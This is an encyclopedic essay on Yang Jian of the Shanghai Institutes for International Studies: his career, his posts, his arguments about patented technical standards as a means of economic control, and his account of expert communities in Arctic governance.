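# The career and writings of Yang Jian of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies

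## Education, research posts and leadership at SIIS

Yang Jian (杨剑) is a Chinese scholar of international political economy. He works at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a foreign affairs research institute, and was one of its vice presidents from about the end of 2010 until at least February 2022. He has written mainly on the politics of cyberspace and technical standards, and on Arctic governance.

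SIIS was founded in 1960 and belongs to the Shanghai city government. The World Economic Forum's *Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS)* describes it as among the first government-affiliated think tanks in China to study international affairs. Its researchers cover world politics, economics, security and China's foreign relations, and their first duty is to advise. SIIS's annual report for 2019 gives its purpose as serving the decisions of the Communist Party and the government. It counts more than 250 policy reports to government departments that year, along with eight academic books and some thirty articles in leading journals, so scholars at SIIS write for officials as well as for other scholars. SIIS then had a little over 100 research and support posts. Six institutes dealt with broad subjects such as foreign policy, the world economy and global governance, five centres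 dealt with regions of the world, and a sixth centre dealt with the oceans and the poles. SIIS's *2014 Annual report* puts the city government first among its sources of funding, ahead of project funding and donations.

Global governance, a term that recurs in Yang's posts and book titles, is the making and keeping of rules on problems that cross borders, without a world government. SIIS gives as examples terrorism, economic crises, cross-border crime, epidemics and climate change. According to SIIS, the Chinese government first spoke of global economic governance after the financial crisis of 2008, and the Communist Party first used the wider term in the report to its 2012 congress. SIIS uses the term broadly, and its research plan for 2020 listed the digital economy, computer networks, arms control, the oceans and the polar regions together as fields of international governance. Both of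 Yang's subjects are among these fields, and in both, states are still arguing over what the rules should be.

Yang Jian is easy to confuse with Yang Jiemian (杨洁勉), who was president of SIIS from 2007 to 2013, according to China-US Focus' *Jiemian YANG* (2019). The two led the institute together for several years. SIIS's *Seminar & Conference*, a list of events from around 2012, includes both President Yang Jiemian and Vice President Yang Jian at a meeting with Ambassador Hu Xiaodi. Their training differs. Yang Jiemian took a master's degree at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy in the United States and a doctorate at Shanghai International Studies University, according to SIIS's *Yang Jiemian*. He was still receiving visitors for SIIS in 2026 as chairman of its academic advisory council, so a recent mention of a senior "Professor Yang" of SIIS may mean either man.

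### From history to international political economy

*Yang Jian*, the SIIS staff profile, lists a master's degree in history from Soochow University and a doctorate in economics from the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences (SASS), a large research academy that also awards degrees. Yang also worked at SASS, as deputy director of the department of international political economy in its Institute of World Economy. A typical question in that field is why one country's firms come to collect licence fees on a technology that other countries' firms must use, and how governments respond. Answering it requires both economics and the study of diplomacy. Yang's later work on technical standards belongs to this tradition.

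SIIS does not date any of these steps, so it is unclear whether he finished the doctorate before or during his time in the SASS post. SIIS also does not give the year he joined its staff or list any post he may have held there before the vice presidency. He was already near the top of the institute at the earliest date on record.

### Vice president

The earliest mention of Yang as vice president is in an older part of SIIS's events list, *Seminar & Conference*. On 28 December, "Vice Presidents Chen Dongxiao and Yang Jian" met Liu Jinsong, the deputy director of a research bureau. The next day, the two visited the research office of the Communist Party's International Department, which handles the party's foreign contacts. The list omits the year, but it was most likely 2010, because these entries come after several from October 2010 and before a group from March.

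The earliest firm date for Yang as vice president is 6 July 2011, when he presided over a conference in Shanghai on China's polar strategy and interests. SIIS organised it with the Polar Research Institute of China. SIIS's *Governance and Cooperation* (2016) has a web date five years after the conference, but the conference's title gives the year as 2011. The guests came from the national polar administration, the foreign ministry's department of treaty and law, the National Defence University and several civilian universities.

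Yang signed *China and Arctic Affairs*, a commentary for the 2012 *Arctic Yearbook*, as vice president. By 2014 Chen Dongxiao had become president. That year Yang led a delegation to the Czech Republic for a meeting of Chinese and Central European think tanks, and he met Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson, then president of Iceland. SIIS names him as vice president on both occasions. According to SIIS's *Prof. Yang Jian meets with Mr. Kjell Stokvik* (2018), he was still vice president on 17 October 2018, when he discussed China's polar policy and Arctic shipping with the head of a polar logistics centre. In January 2019 he travelled to Finland, Sweden and Norway, visiting the Finnish Institute of International Affairs and the port authority of Gothenburg and attending the Arctic Frontiers conference in Tromsø. SIIS reported the trip under the heading of global governance and "new frontiers".

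The last dated use of the title is from 24 February 2022, when the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* printed a page of articles by Ding, Yang and colleagues (2022). The note under Yang's article, on technical standards, describes him as vice president and research fellow of SIIS. Counting only from the conference of July 2011, he had by then been vice president for more than ten and a half years, under two presidents.

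It is harder to establish when he left the vice presidency, because his biographies differ. SIIS now lists him as a senior fellow at its Institute for Global Governance Studies and does not include the vice presidency among his current or previous positions. *Yang Jian*, a profile by the China-Nordic Arctic Research Center (CNARC), a network of Chinese and Nordic institutes, still lists him as vice president, as does *Dr. Yang Jian*, a speaker's biography from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. All three biographies are undated.

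The CNARC text includes a book from 2019, so it was written or revised in that year or later. It could have been accurate at the time, since Yang was certainly vice president in 2019. A partner organisation has little reason to keep a biography up to date, and an organisation that hosts guest speakers has even less. The omission by his own employer deserves more weight. The heading of Yang's SIIS profile, "Senior Research Fellow", proves nothing, because SIIS's *Chen Dongxiao* has the same heading and Chen is the president. But the first sentence of Chen's profile says he is president, whereas Yang's profile gives him no post in the leadership of SIIS. It would be odd for SIIS to leave out the office of a serving vice president.

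More recent notices support the same conclusion but do not establish the date. SIIS's *Visits*, a list of foreign visitors from June to 11 November 2026, names Chen Dongxiao as president and Li Kaisheng as vice president and does not mention Yang Jian. His absence is weak evidence by itself because the list covers only those months. Li, who also worked at SASS earlier in his career according to SIIS's *Leader Profile*, was vice president by 2 August 2023, when he met a World Bank team (SIIS, 2023).

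SIIS has often had more than one vice president, so Li's arrival does not necessarily mark Yang's departure. Chen and Yang both held the title in 2010, as did Yang and Yan Anlin in 2019. At most, one can conclude that Yang probably gave up the vice presidency at some point after February 2022 and stayed on as a senior fellow.

### Posts outside the institute

The SIIS and CNARC profiles share whole sentences, so evidently one is based on the other or both are based on a common source. They differ on several of his other roles. In the table, "current" means current when the profile was written.

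| Post | SIIS | CNARC |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president, SIIS | not listed | current |
| Senior fellow, SIIS | current | current |
| Professor of political science and doctoral supervisor, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics | current | not listed |
| Director, Institute for International Organization and Global Governance, at the same university | current | current |
| Deputy director, CNARC | current | current |
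| Vice chairman, Pacific Society of China | current | current |
| Member, Arctic Circle Mission Council on Global Arctic | not listed | current |
| Chairman, academic steering committee, Polar Research Center, South China Business College | not listed | current |
| Executive vice-chairman, Shanghai Institute for International Strategic Studies | past | past |
| Vice chairman, Shanghai Society of Taiwan Studies | past | not listed |
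| Researcher, Cross-Strait Relations Research Center | past | not listed |
| Editorial board, *Arctic Yearbook* | past | past |
| Editorial board, *Review of Policy Research* | past | past |
| Deputy director, department of international political economy, SASS Institute of World Economy | past | past |

Yang's directorship at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics overlaps with his work at SIIS. The university and SIIS jointly run the institute he directs, for both teaching and research, and SIIS listed it among its new platforms in 2019. Yang held the post while he was vice president of SIIS, since CNARC and the Wilson Center both give him the two titles at once. The professorship appears only in the SIIS profile. If that profile is the later one, as seems likely, his university work may have grown as his administrative duties at SIIS ended, but there are no dates to confirm this.

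Most of Yang's other current roles concern the Arctic or the sea. He is deputy director of CNARC, through which Chinese and Nordic research institutes work together on Arctic questions. CNARC's *Shanghai Institutes for International Studies* lists him as the contact for SIIS and dates the opening of the institute's centre for maritime and polar studies to 2011. The polar strategy conference took place that same year, so Yang's rise at SIIS roughly coincided with the institute's move into polar research.

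The Arctic Circle is an international forum on Arctic affairs, and its mission council on the "Global Arctic" deals with how the region and the rest of the world affect each other. Grímsson, whom Yang had met in 2014, visited SIIS as the forum's chairman in May 2019 and gave a lecture. SIIS counted the forum's China meeting among its own conferences that year. Yang chairs the committee that guides the academic work of a polar research centre at South China Business College. The Pacific Society of China is a national learned society for research on the Pacific.

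Yang also appears to have served on the academic committee of Tongji University's *极地国际问题研究通讯* (2022), a quarterly newsletter on international polar issues, a role missing from both profiles. The issue of 30 June 2022 lists a 杨剑 among the committee's twelve members. It gives no affiliations, but this is almost certainly the same person, given the shared name, city and small field. The members are listed by the number of brush strokes in their surnames, so the order doesn't indicate rank. It is unknown whether he still sits on the committee.

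His two past posts on Taiwan stand out because neither profile lists Taiwan among his specialities. The Shanghai Society of Taiwan Studies is a local association of scholars, and the Cross-Strait Relations Research Center is a mainland body that studies relations with Taiwan. Such posts are less surprising for a senior member of SIIS than for an economist elsewhere. SIIS has an institute for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and in 2014 it described its annual conference on Taiwan in China's relations with Europe as held under the leadership of the central government's Taiwan Affairs Office. SIIS is also an institutional member of the Shanghai Institute for International Strategic Studies, a society where he was executive vice-chairman. The two bodies held a joint conference on China-US relations in October 2019.

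The two editorial boards match the two halves of his research. The *Arctic Yearbook* publishes research and commentary on the region each year, and *Review of Policy Research* covers the politics of science, technology and the environment. Both profiles describe him as a former member of these boards, so he had probably left them while he was still vice president.

In 2016 he was also a "Shanghai Leading Talent", a title the city gives to senior specialists in many fields. SIIS mentions it alongside a municipal first prize for his 2012 book on cyberspace. Both honours came from the city, whose government also funds SIIS.

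## Power and wealth in cyberspace and technical standards

Shanghai People's Publishing House published Yang's book on the digital world, 数字边疆的权力与财富 (roughly "power and wealth on the digital frontier"), in 2012. In English, SIIS calls the book "Power and Wealth in Cyberspace" in Yang's staff profile and "Power and Wealth on the Cyber frontier" on a page about the book. According to SIIS, it won a first prize in the book category of the 12th Shanghai Municipal Philosophy and Social Sciences Award.

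In the book, Yang examines how power in cyberspace directs resources and wealth. Yang traces the history of cyberspace and then uses theories from international economics and politics to examine its technological, market and political dimensions, according to SIIS's *Power and Wealth on the Cyber frontier*. The book's premise is that information technology has fundamentally changed the world's economic and political order, so scholars who treat it as one limited factor in their own field will miss much of its effect. SIIS's one-paragraph summary includes none of the book's findings.

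Yang's reasoning is easier to follow in his February 2022 *Wenhui Daily* article on technical standards. He uses the same three dimensions there, describing competition over standards as technological, economic and political at once.

### How a shared standard becomes a means of control

A technical standard is a written specification that lets products from different makers work together. Yang begins with the benefits of standards, which describe products in a common code so that consumers, and manufacturers who buy from each other, can more easily find out what they are buying. Standards also make parts compatible. A village workshop needed skill but no general standard to cast a sickle or weave a basket, and early standards were mostly weights and measures for trade and transport. This changed with machine production, when factories in different countries began to make parts for the same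 machine. Yang treats standards of this kind as public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others.

Yang thinks information technology changed the role of technical standards from the 1990s. Many specifications from multinational companies became de facto standards, meaning that the market adopted them without an official body setting them. Many of these contained patented inventions, so anyone making a compatible product needed the patent owner's permission, usually for a fee. Yang sums this up in a Chinese slogan that means turning patents into standards and standards into licences. He credits standards with helping the United States and its companies gather unprecedented wealth.

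Suppose a Shanghai company makes water meters that send their readings by radio. At first only its own receivers can read them, so a city that buys the meters must buy the receivers too. The company then publishes its radio format as a standard. Other makers adopt it, cities can mix brands, and buyers can look for a label instead of testing every pair of devices. But suppose the format requires a data compression method that the company has patented. Each rival then has to pay the company, say, 2 yuan per meter. If rivals sell ten million meters a year, the company collects 20 million yuan. A rival could avoid the fee by using another method, but cities' existing receivers could not read its meters.

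In Yang's view, a government can stop goods at a border, but knowledge and data cross it easily. He argues that standards protected by intellectual property law have become the boundary at which states control such resources. In the example, an engineer in any country can read how the compression works, but the profits still go to Shanghai. He thinks the system favours those already ahead because they own the inventions that everyone else has to build on. The fees can also pay for research into the next version of the standard, although Yang doesn't state this explicitly.

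Baark (2021), in *China's International Technology Standards Strategy and the Digital Silk Road*, found that Chinese industries had felt compelled to follow international standards, which were often built on Western firms' intellectual property. Makers of information and communications equipment had to include licence fees in their costs.

"Control" may still be too strong a word for how a standard spreads. In *技术权威与数字时代的国际技术竞争*, a study of international competition in mobile communications, Shen Yi and Gong Yunmu (2023) argue that leading countries hold a "technical authority". Such a country locks in the path along which a technology and its rules develop, and others follow voluntarily, without coercion or an exchange of benefits, though the relationship is unequal. This explains better than Yang's account why the rival meter makers adopt the format. Once they have adopted it, however,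 they are legally obliged to pay the fee, and there Yang's emphasis on intellectual property law seems right.

### Four conditions for a national standard

Yang traces the history behind China's present standards strategy. The first Qin emperor unified currency, script, weights and measures more than two thousand years ago, but in Yang's account little progress followed until modern times. The People's Republic started again in 1949, largely cut off from the main industrial economies, and standardisation grew quickly only after the reforms of 1978. Yang says China first aligned itself with international practice, then went through a period of opening, and now plans its standards for the whole world. He describes the strategy as a way of breaking out of an encirclement, because the West has dominated the international system.

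*Standardization in China*, a paper with links to the World Bank, describes a similar sequence with dates, in which China adopted international standards from 1978 to 2000, caught up from 2001 to 2015, and has since been a key setter of standards. Unlike Yang's account, it limits China's leadership to specific sectors.

Yang names four conditions for a country that wants to set international standards. One is industrial scale, because a producer has to open the market in one go and then hold it through several generations of products. The meter company would therefore need to ship in volume before a competing format took hold. Another is innovation backed by the country's own patents. A standard is always attached to products, and Yang says it cannot serve its purpose without home-owned intellectual property. If a foreign company owned the compression method, the Shanghai firm would still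 have to pay the fee even though its name was on the standard.

The standard also needs a large market. Yang points to the number of Chinese users, their purchasing power, their appetite for new products, and the markets China has opened through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. A foreign meter maker that wants orders from Chinese cities has a strong reason to adopt the Chinese format. The last condition is political backing. Yang argues that without it, a country may have to abandon a standard under foreign pressure even if it has the market and the technical ability. He adds that such a country can do nothing about those who use the standard without paying.

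Some evidence supports the importance of politics. According to Cai Cuihong's (2018) article on geopolitics in cyberspace, *网络地缘政治*, the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE had to leave the American market after a US congressional committee investigation that began in 2011. The case shows that a foreign government can shut out suppliers that have scale and technology. It also counts against Yang's confidence that China's higher standing has given its companies unprecedented bargaining power, since political backing at home did not keep the American market open to them.

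Yang believes that China already has the basic conditions for success. Two years later, Sun Ruochen, Zhang Lei, Li Linzhe and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic in *Promoting Cyberspace Governance Through Technical Standards*. They listed weak core technology in cyberspace, too little say in international standards, and an immature system for standard-essential patents, which are patents that anyone following a standard must use. They also found disappointing network effects, the gains in value that a standard gets from each new user, for Chinese standards. This bears on Yang's argument about the market, because a country with a huge number of users can still fail to win a following for its standards. Of his four conditions, industrial scale looks the safest and home-owned patents the most doubtful.

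### Shanghai's part, and the place of AI

The article appeared in a Shanghai newspaper, and its practical advice is for the city. Shanghai wants to be a science and technology centre with global influence, and Yang thinks it should become a hub for international technical standards as part of that plan. He makes five proposals:

1. Combine the city's policies on standards, talent and intellectual property. Shanghai should attract more national standards committees and train people to work in international bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union.
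2. Promote mutual recognition of standards with Belt and Road countries, so that "soft" links between rules accompany the "hard" links of infrastructure. Chinese standards, operating systems and management methods should take root in local markets, companies and vocational schools.
3. Use standards to attract inventors. Most innovations in information technology depend on a large system such as those of Huawei, Apple or Google, and people can contribute to a Shanghai system from a distance.
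4. Use the China International Import Expo, a trade fair for foreign sellers held in Shanghai, to persuade foreign companies to adopt Chinese versions of international standards through licensing, compatibility and market cooperation.
5. Draw on the industries of the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, to give its research institutes and leading companies more influence over industry and regional standards.

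AI appears only in the proposal on combining the city's policies. Yang wants Shanghai's companies and institutes to join international work on AI standards, and he lists AI with engineering, information technology and biopharmaceuticals as a field in which standards can show industrial strength. He also wants some standards to reflect social ethics and the aims of global governance, with provisions on the environment, low carbon emissions and health. Here he is discussing standards in general, and he doesn't say what an ethical standard for AI would require.

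Ding Botao of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences wrote the longer discussion of AI on the same newspaper page, and proposes insurance for AI companies and a governance system that includes the public. Yang Cheng and Peng Zhifeng wrote a third article there, on Shanghai's contribution to international standards.

The same caution applies to SIIS publications. *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023), on international rules for AI, has seven authors, including Lu Chuanying, Tian Li and Feng Shuai, but not Yang. Feng, a deputy director of an SIIS institute, returned to the subject in *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (2026), a contribution to that year's Shanghai Forum. Yang's 2022 article is the only text touching on AI that can firmly be credited to him, though he may have signed others. It predates the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show his view of the systems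 that followed.

Chinese standards work on AI has since become much more specific. Ma's *China Moves to Standardize AI Agents* (2026) describes the country's first national standards for interoperability between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The standards cover identity codes, interaction protocols, and how agents discover each other and call on software tools. Ma thinks the aim is to settle the rules and infrastructure before large-scale purchasing begins. *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, mentions further work on evaluating agents, within a planned framework that also covers trading and governance.

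This fits Yang's view that AI belongs in a national standards strategy. It fits less well with his emphasis on de facto standards that emerge from products and competition, because the official standards are meant to come before much of the market exists. An official standard can bind Chinese buyers, but foreign developers still need a reason to adopt it.

### Can China escape the structure Yang criticises?

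Yang describes patented standards as a tool that leading companies use to extend their power and wealth, and then urges China to create such standards. The two positions are compatible if he objects to China's place in the system rather than to the system itself, and much of the article supports that reading. He calls setting standards an important way to increase wealth, and he sides with patent owners when he complains about people who use a standard without paying for it.

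Yang says that China needs de facto standards tied to its companies' intellectual property, but also standards that are public goods and help the economies of the countries that adopt them. He wants Chinese companies at the core of the strategy, but he doesn't want to limit it to them. He thinks foreign companies should be able to benefit from Chinese standards and foreign inventors should be able to build on them.

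The public-goods part of the answer is more substantial but also vaguer. The water meter company could give up its fee on the radio format and earn money from better meters, or it could keep charging. Yang gives no rule for deciding which standards should be free and doesn't say who should decide. Without such a rule, a government that adopts a Chinese standard has little protection against later fees.

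Openness to foreign firms is a weaker answer. A foreign maker that adopts the meter format gains access to Chinese cities, but it pays 2 yuan per meter and may have no vote on the next version. Yang describes such companies as users and promoters of Chinese standards, not joint authors. He notes that inventors everywhere hope Apple and Google will adopt their ideas, so the American-led system is already open in this sense. Mutual recognition would go further, since each side would have to accept the other's standards. But Yang also hopes that spreading Chinese standards will prepare world markets for goods from the Yangtze River Delta.

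Cai Cuihong's article *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?*, from 2025 or 2026, partly supports Yang's hope that rivalry and openness can go together. It discusses the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. Cai argues that AI intensifies competition between great powers over technology, standards and public narratives, but also deepens their economic and security dependence on each other and encourages cooperation among technical communities. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition" and advises China to strengthen its own technology while taking part in global governance and working with other countries.

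If Cai is right, no country can use a standard purely to shut others out, because its own companies depend on foreign suppliers and customers. That dependence restrains the owner of a standard more reliably than goodwill would, but this restraint works best between countries of similar power. A small Belt and Road country that adopts the Shanghai meters has much less to bargain with than the United States, and Yang's promise of public goods matters most for such countries.

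### Cai Cuihong on moving beyond geopolitics

Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, had made the case for cooperation in cyberspace several years earlier, with security as the main concern. In a 2018 article, Cai starts from the observation that cyberspace has a geography. Cables, servers and data centres stand on some country's territory, users live under some government, and governments have been taking more control. Online barriers between China and the United States therefore tend to follow political borders. Cai's examples include filtering, security reviews of foreign equipment, the preference for domestic technology, and language. By Cai's figures, 98.3 per cent of users of *China Daily*'s English website were in China and 0.4 per cent were in the United States.

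Yang and Cai both see borders returning to a network that many people expected to abolish them. For Yang, patents and licences form these borders, and a company can profit on both sides of them, while Cai's borders depend more on territory, law and military power. They also seem to disagree about how much technology has changed world politics. According to SIIS's summary of Yang's book, information technology has fundamentally changed the world order, whereas Cai concludes that cyberspace has adapted to traditional geopolitics rather than the reverse. The fate of Huawei and ZTE in the United States supports Cai's view, while the licence fees that Chinese manufacturers pay fit Yang's better.

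Cai argues for moving beyond geopolitics because geopolitical thinking starts from conflict. Cai considers this the main reason China and the United States trust each other so little, and points out that neither can shape the order of cyberspace alone. The alternative is a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", which Xi Jinping proposed in 2015 and under which countries would manage cyberspace together. Yang appeals to the related idea of a shared future for mankind when he asks for standards with ethical content.

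Cai's recommendations contain a tension much like Yang's. Cai recommends that China make cyberspace part of its overall geopolitical strategy, build stable digital links with its neighbours, strengthen its cyber defence and deterrence, and improve its international image. Two of the four are conventional tools of rivalry. Cai acknowledges the tension more openly than Yang, saying that geopolitics describes the present while the shared community is largely a vision. Yang moves from criticising the existing power structure to advising Shanghai without discussing how the two conflict.

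Cai has also made an argument closer to Yang's criticism of American companies. Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* summarises an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal, in which Cai argues that American companies' dominance across all areas of technology harms other countries. In *人工智能时代网络空间的本体重构与治理转型*, an article on cyberspace in the age of AI, Cai suggests that power is moving away from control over points of entry and into AI models and the technical systems around them. Yang similarly argued that standards give their owners influence through the products that other people build. However, other companies can read a written standard before they adopt it, while even the developers of an AI model may not fully understand how it works.

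## The role of experts in Arctic governance

In his Arctic writing, Yang describes a different kind of influence from the control he saw in technical standards. He believes that climate scientists and biologists also shape the rules governments adopt, even though they mostly publish their findings for anyone to use instead of licensing them.

### The Arctic books

CNARC lists four Arctic titles from 2014 to 2019 as Yang's books, without saying which he wrote and which he edited. He produced all four with other people. Xia Liping of Tongji University, in the university's polar newsletter for December 2020, credits two of them to "Yang Jian and others": 北极治理新论 (*New Perspectives on the Arctic Governance*, 2014) and 科学家与全球治理 (2018), which CNARC calls *Science Community and Global Governance*. The 2014 book covers theories of governance, the bodies involved, case studies from particular fields,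 and China's position.

Yang edited the other two books, so they are better evidence of his collaborations than of his own views. He co-edited *Asian Countries and the Arctic Future* (2015) with Leiv Lunde and Iselin Stensdal of the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, a Norwegian research institute. The book came out of a conference that SIIS and the institute held in Shanghai in April 2014, and the Chinese version appeared before the English one, according to the institute's *New book*. The University of Lapland names Yang as editor of 北极合作的北欧路径 (*Sino-Nordic Arctic Cooperation*, 2019) in its record of a chapter by Sanna Kopra on Nordic contributions to climate politics.

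The 2018 book combines his interest in science with his polar work. Xia says it uses the Arctic as a case for studying how scientists interact with the other parties in a system of governance, and the mechanisms by which they influence it. In a February 2020 preface to a book by Xia and colleagues, reprinted by Tongji University, Yang explained why the Arctic suits such a study. The region is rich in resources and easily damaged, so people need to know before drilling how human activity disturbs the migration and breeding of animals and what an oil spill would do. Yang calls this knowledge a necessary condition for developing the resources.

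### Four kinds of knowledge

Yang (2023), in *How Expert Communities Contribute to the Arctic Governance Systems*, sets out his argument about experts in English. He wrote it as a briefing note for the *Arctic Yearbook*, on whose editorial board he had once served. His starting point is that human activity in the Arctic has grown faster than the rules for it, partly because people still know too little about the region. He thinks governance needs four kinds of knowledge:

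1. Observed facts about matters such as climate, glaciers and sea ice, from which scientists can work out causes and make predictions. Yang's example is the monitoring programme of the Arctic Council, the forum of the eight Arctic states. Its reports help to decide which problems are most urgent.
2. Means of protecting the environment. Scientists who understand how an ecosystem fits together can tell a local government where to draw the boundaries of a protected area.
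3. Technology for sustainable development, including green production methods. The aim is to keep the speed and scale of development within what the Arctic ecosystem can support.
4. Shared beliefs that support the rules. If the public accepts the findings and the goals, Yang argues, institutions can change faster and at lower cost.

Shared beliefs differ from knowledge in the usual sense, because instruments can show whether sea ice is shrinking but not how much a country ought to pay to slow the loss. Yang nevertheless considers them crucial to international cooperation, since many causes of Arctic change lie outside the region. He sees the admission of China, India, Japan and South Korea as observers to the Arctic Council partly as a way to spread knowledge of the Arctic, and he sees a similar purpose in the China-Nordic Arctic Research Center (CNARC).

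### Influence without money or office

Yang defines power as the ability to lead or constrain others through an advantage in strength, resources or institutions. Experts have only knowledge, so they have to work through decision-makers, who can allocate resources, and the public, who as taxpayers and voters can support or oppose what the decision-makers do.

Yang borrows two ideas to explain how this works. "Soft power", from the American political scientist Joseph Nye, is the ability to get what one wants by attraction rather than coercion. Experts exercise it when they teach. People who accept the science may come to prefer the policies and standards that experts derive from it, without being threatened or paid. Yang thinks that most people educated in this way also accept an ethic based on knowledge. He cites no evidence for this, and it is a large step, since a voter can believe every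 temperature record and still oppose a fuel tax.

The other idea is the "epistemic community", which Yang traces to John Ruggie, a scholar of international organisations. This is a network of specialists whom the public recognises as authorities in their field and who use their contacts across borders to influence policy. The concept explains how scattered experts can have a combined effect, whereas soft power explains why someone might defer to any one of them. For example, a Norwegian and a Chinese oceanographer might measure the same trend, debate its cause and come to agree. If each then advises officials at home, two governments that distrust each other receive the same advice from people they trust.

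Yang says such networks helped to protect the ozone layer, control acid rain in Europe and reduce pollution in the Mediterranean. Drawing on the political scientist Peter Haas, he says they make their influence last by setting goals, forming coalitions behind policies based on their knowledge, and creating international organisations. He also thinks experts have more room to act internationally than at home, because international bodies have no strong executive and, he believes, place fewer restrictions on the flow of information.

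### Roles at the negotiating table

Yang says that at an Arctic negotiation, governments hold power, companies hold capital, indigenous peoples hold rights and experts hold knowledge. He thinks experts also speak for future generations when they talk about sustainability, and for other species, such as polar bears, when they present data on biodiversity. He describes this as playing the role of "right holders", a term he also uses for indigenous peoples.

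Experts can also compete with governments by proposing a different policy. If a government won't spend money or pass laws, experts can put pressure on it through the media, public opinion and international organisations. Yang adds that expert authority helps an international organisation stand up to its most powerful members, which often have something close to a veto. Finally, many bodies with overlapping tasks deal with the Arctic, and the same scientists often advise several of them. These scientists can follow each body's work and try to keep the bodies' goals consistent.

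Yang's fullest example is fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where experts mainly applied pressure. In April 2012, at a polar science conference in Montreal, the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, handed out a letter in which 2,000 scientists asked governments to agree to prevent uncontrolled commercial fishing in the area until scientists had fully investigated it. Scientists and campaigners then talked with governments and with fishing and indigenous leaders for about five years. In July 2015 the five states bordering the Arctic Ocean signed a non-binding statement that they would not authorise their vessels to fish there. In October 2018 they joined Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union in signing an agreement on unregulated fishing.

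The sequence fits Yang's account well. The scientists had no power to close the area, and within seven years governments had agreed to much of what the scientists asked for. But the sequence doesn't show how much the letter mattered, and Yang himself says that experts cannot take all the credit for Arctic policy in general. Governments also gave up fairly little by agreeing, since it is easier to postpone a future fishery than to shut down one that already employs people. Yang has no comparable example of experts persuading governments to give up a large existing industry.

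### Who lets experts speak for others?

Unlike the members of an indigenous organisation, polar bears and people not yet born can't say what they want or replace a representative who misrepresents them. Yang doesn't say who appoints experts to speak for them. He relies on the experts' recognised competence, their sense of social responsibility and the scientific custom of open debate, in which anyone may challenge a conclusion.

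These are good reasons to believe a biologist about bears, but weaker reasons to let the biologist decide what people should give up to protect them. If a company wants to build a port near an Arctic village and a survey predicts that the port would reduce the local bear population by a tenth, the biologist can defend the estimate, but it doesn't settle whether the villagers should forgo the jobs. Future generations are even harder to represent, because they might want both the bears and the port.

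Yang distinguishes scientific debate, which aims at agreement on facts, from democratic debate, which aims at agreement on what a society should choose. He wants Arctic rules to come from a combination of the two. On that view, experts could speak for absent parties as advocates, provided that someone else made the decision. But he doesn't draw this limit himself, and calling experts "right holders" blurs it. Relying on public approval as a check on experts is also a problem, because Yang wants them to supply the beliefs by which the public judges policy. Approval may therefore partly reflect what the experts have taught. He does ask for public feedback and compares the process to a town-hall meeting, which helps if the experts are willing to change their proposals in response.

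In the 2020 preface that Tongji University reprinted, Yang contrasts the Arctic Council's position, that people live in the Arctic and need some development, with Greenpeace's demand for an end to resource extraction there. Both sides can cite the same evidence of a fragile environment, so the facts alone may decide little. Yang describes Greenpeace's position as radical and pessimistic, so he evidently doesn't think everyone who claims to speak for nature represents it equally well.

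Experts may also be less independent than the argument requires. In an interview in *21世纪以来中国的北极研究* (Xu and Wang 2021), the Arctic researcher Xu Qingchao says that Chinese scholars in the field have had limited influence on decision-makers, who influence the scholars more than the scholars influence them. Xu is talking about social scientists in China, so the remark doesn't refute Yang's claims about natural scientists or about other countries. But it makes it harder to believe that scholars like Yang, whose institute exists to advise the government, can play the role of competitor.

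### Science after the break of 2022

The harder problem for Yang is the breakdown of cooperation between governments. Xu Qingchao (2025), in *我的十年北极观察*, looks back on ten years of Arctic research and describes a change from a "cooperative Arctic" to a "broken Arctic". Xu puts the turning point at February 2022, when the war in Ukraine split Russia from the other Arctic states (the United States, Canada and the five Nordic countries). The Arctic Council faced the worst crisis in its history, and the cooperation built around it shrank. Informal contact with Russia continued online and in person, and Russia found more partners in the global South.

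Xu thinks politics now suppresses science. Researchers considering work with foreigners ask whether the project, the money and they themselves will be safe. According to Xu, more than thirty Americans registered for one recent conference, but only one scholar and one official came. A US government shutdown kept many away, and some feared losing their jobs if they had contact with the Chinese participants.

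This does the most damage to experts' role as coordinators. Scientists can hardly keep the goals of several organisations consistent if they cannot attend the meetings, and the oceanographers in the earlier example may never compare their measurements. Experts can still advocate for polar bears, although with worse data. Attendance was already a problem before the war. In *Arctic Governance and China's Engagement*, a collection of papers from after September 2020, Yang says that many Chinese institutes could not guarantee that their most suitable experts would attend the Arctic Council's working groups continuously. He attributes this to a lack of experience and to China's procedures for managing foreign travel.

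Yang doesn't mention the war or the split in the Arctic Council in his 2023 note, though he published it more than a year after both began. He comes closest to addressing them in his account of how governance develops, in which experts first identify a problem, then build public agreement, offer policy options, and finally help design lasting institutions. He justifies the last step by saying that disputes between countries can "shake the governance consensus", and that some governments will turn against cooperation when political or economic conditions change. He therefore argues that solid institutions should keep a policy going, and that experts should secure a permanent place in them.

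The fishing agreement partly supports this reply. Xu and Wang count Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 among the events that changed Arctic geopolitics, yet Russia joined the other coastal states in the 2015 statement and the 2018 agreement. So a serious dispute need not end cooperation on a narrow subject. But the Arctic Council was also an established institution with expert groups at its centre, and its work was still disrupted in 2022.

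The difference may be that governments can keep a promise not to fish without meeting each other, whereas joint monitoring needs people, ships and data to cross borders. But even the fishing agreement depends on joint monitoring in the long run, because the scientists wanted fishing to wait for a full investigation. If the investigation stalls, the restriction may survive, but governments will have less and less evidence for deciding when to lift it.

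Yang's reply seems weaker in light of his 2020 preface, where he credits the end of the Cold War with making scientific, environmental and economic cooperation in the Arctic possible. Before that, the region was a front line where American and Soviet missiles deterred each other. If political change had to come first, experts can deepen cooperation that governments permit but probably cannot restore it on their own.

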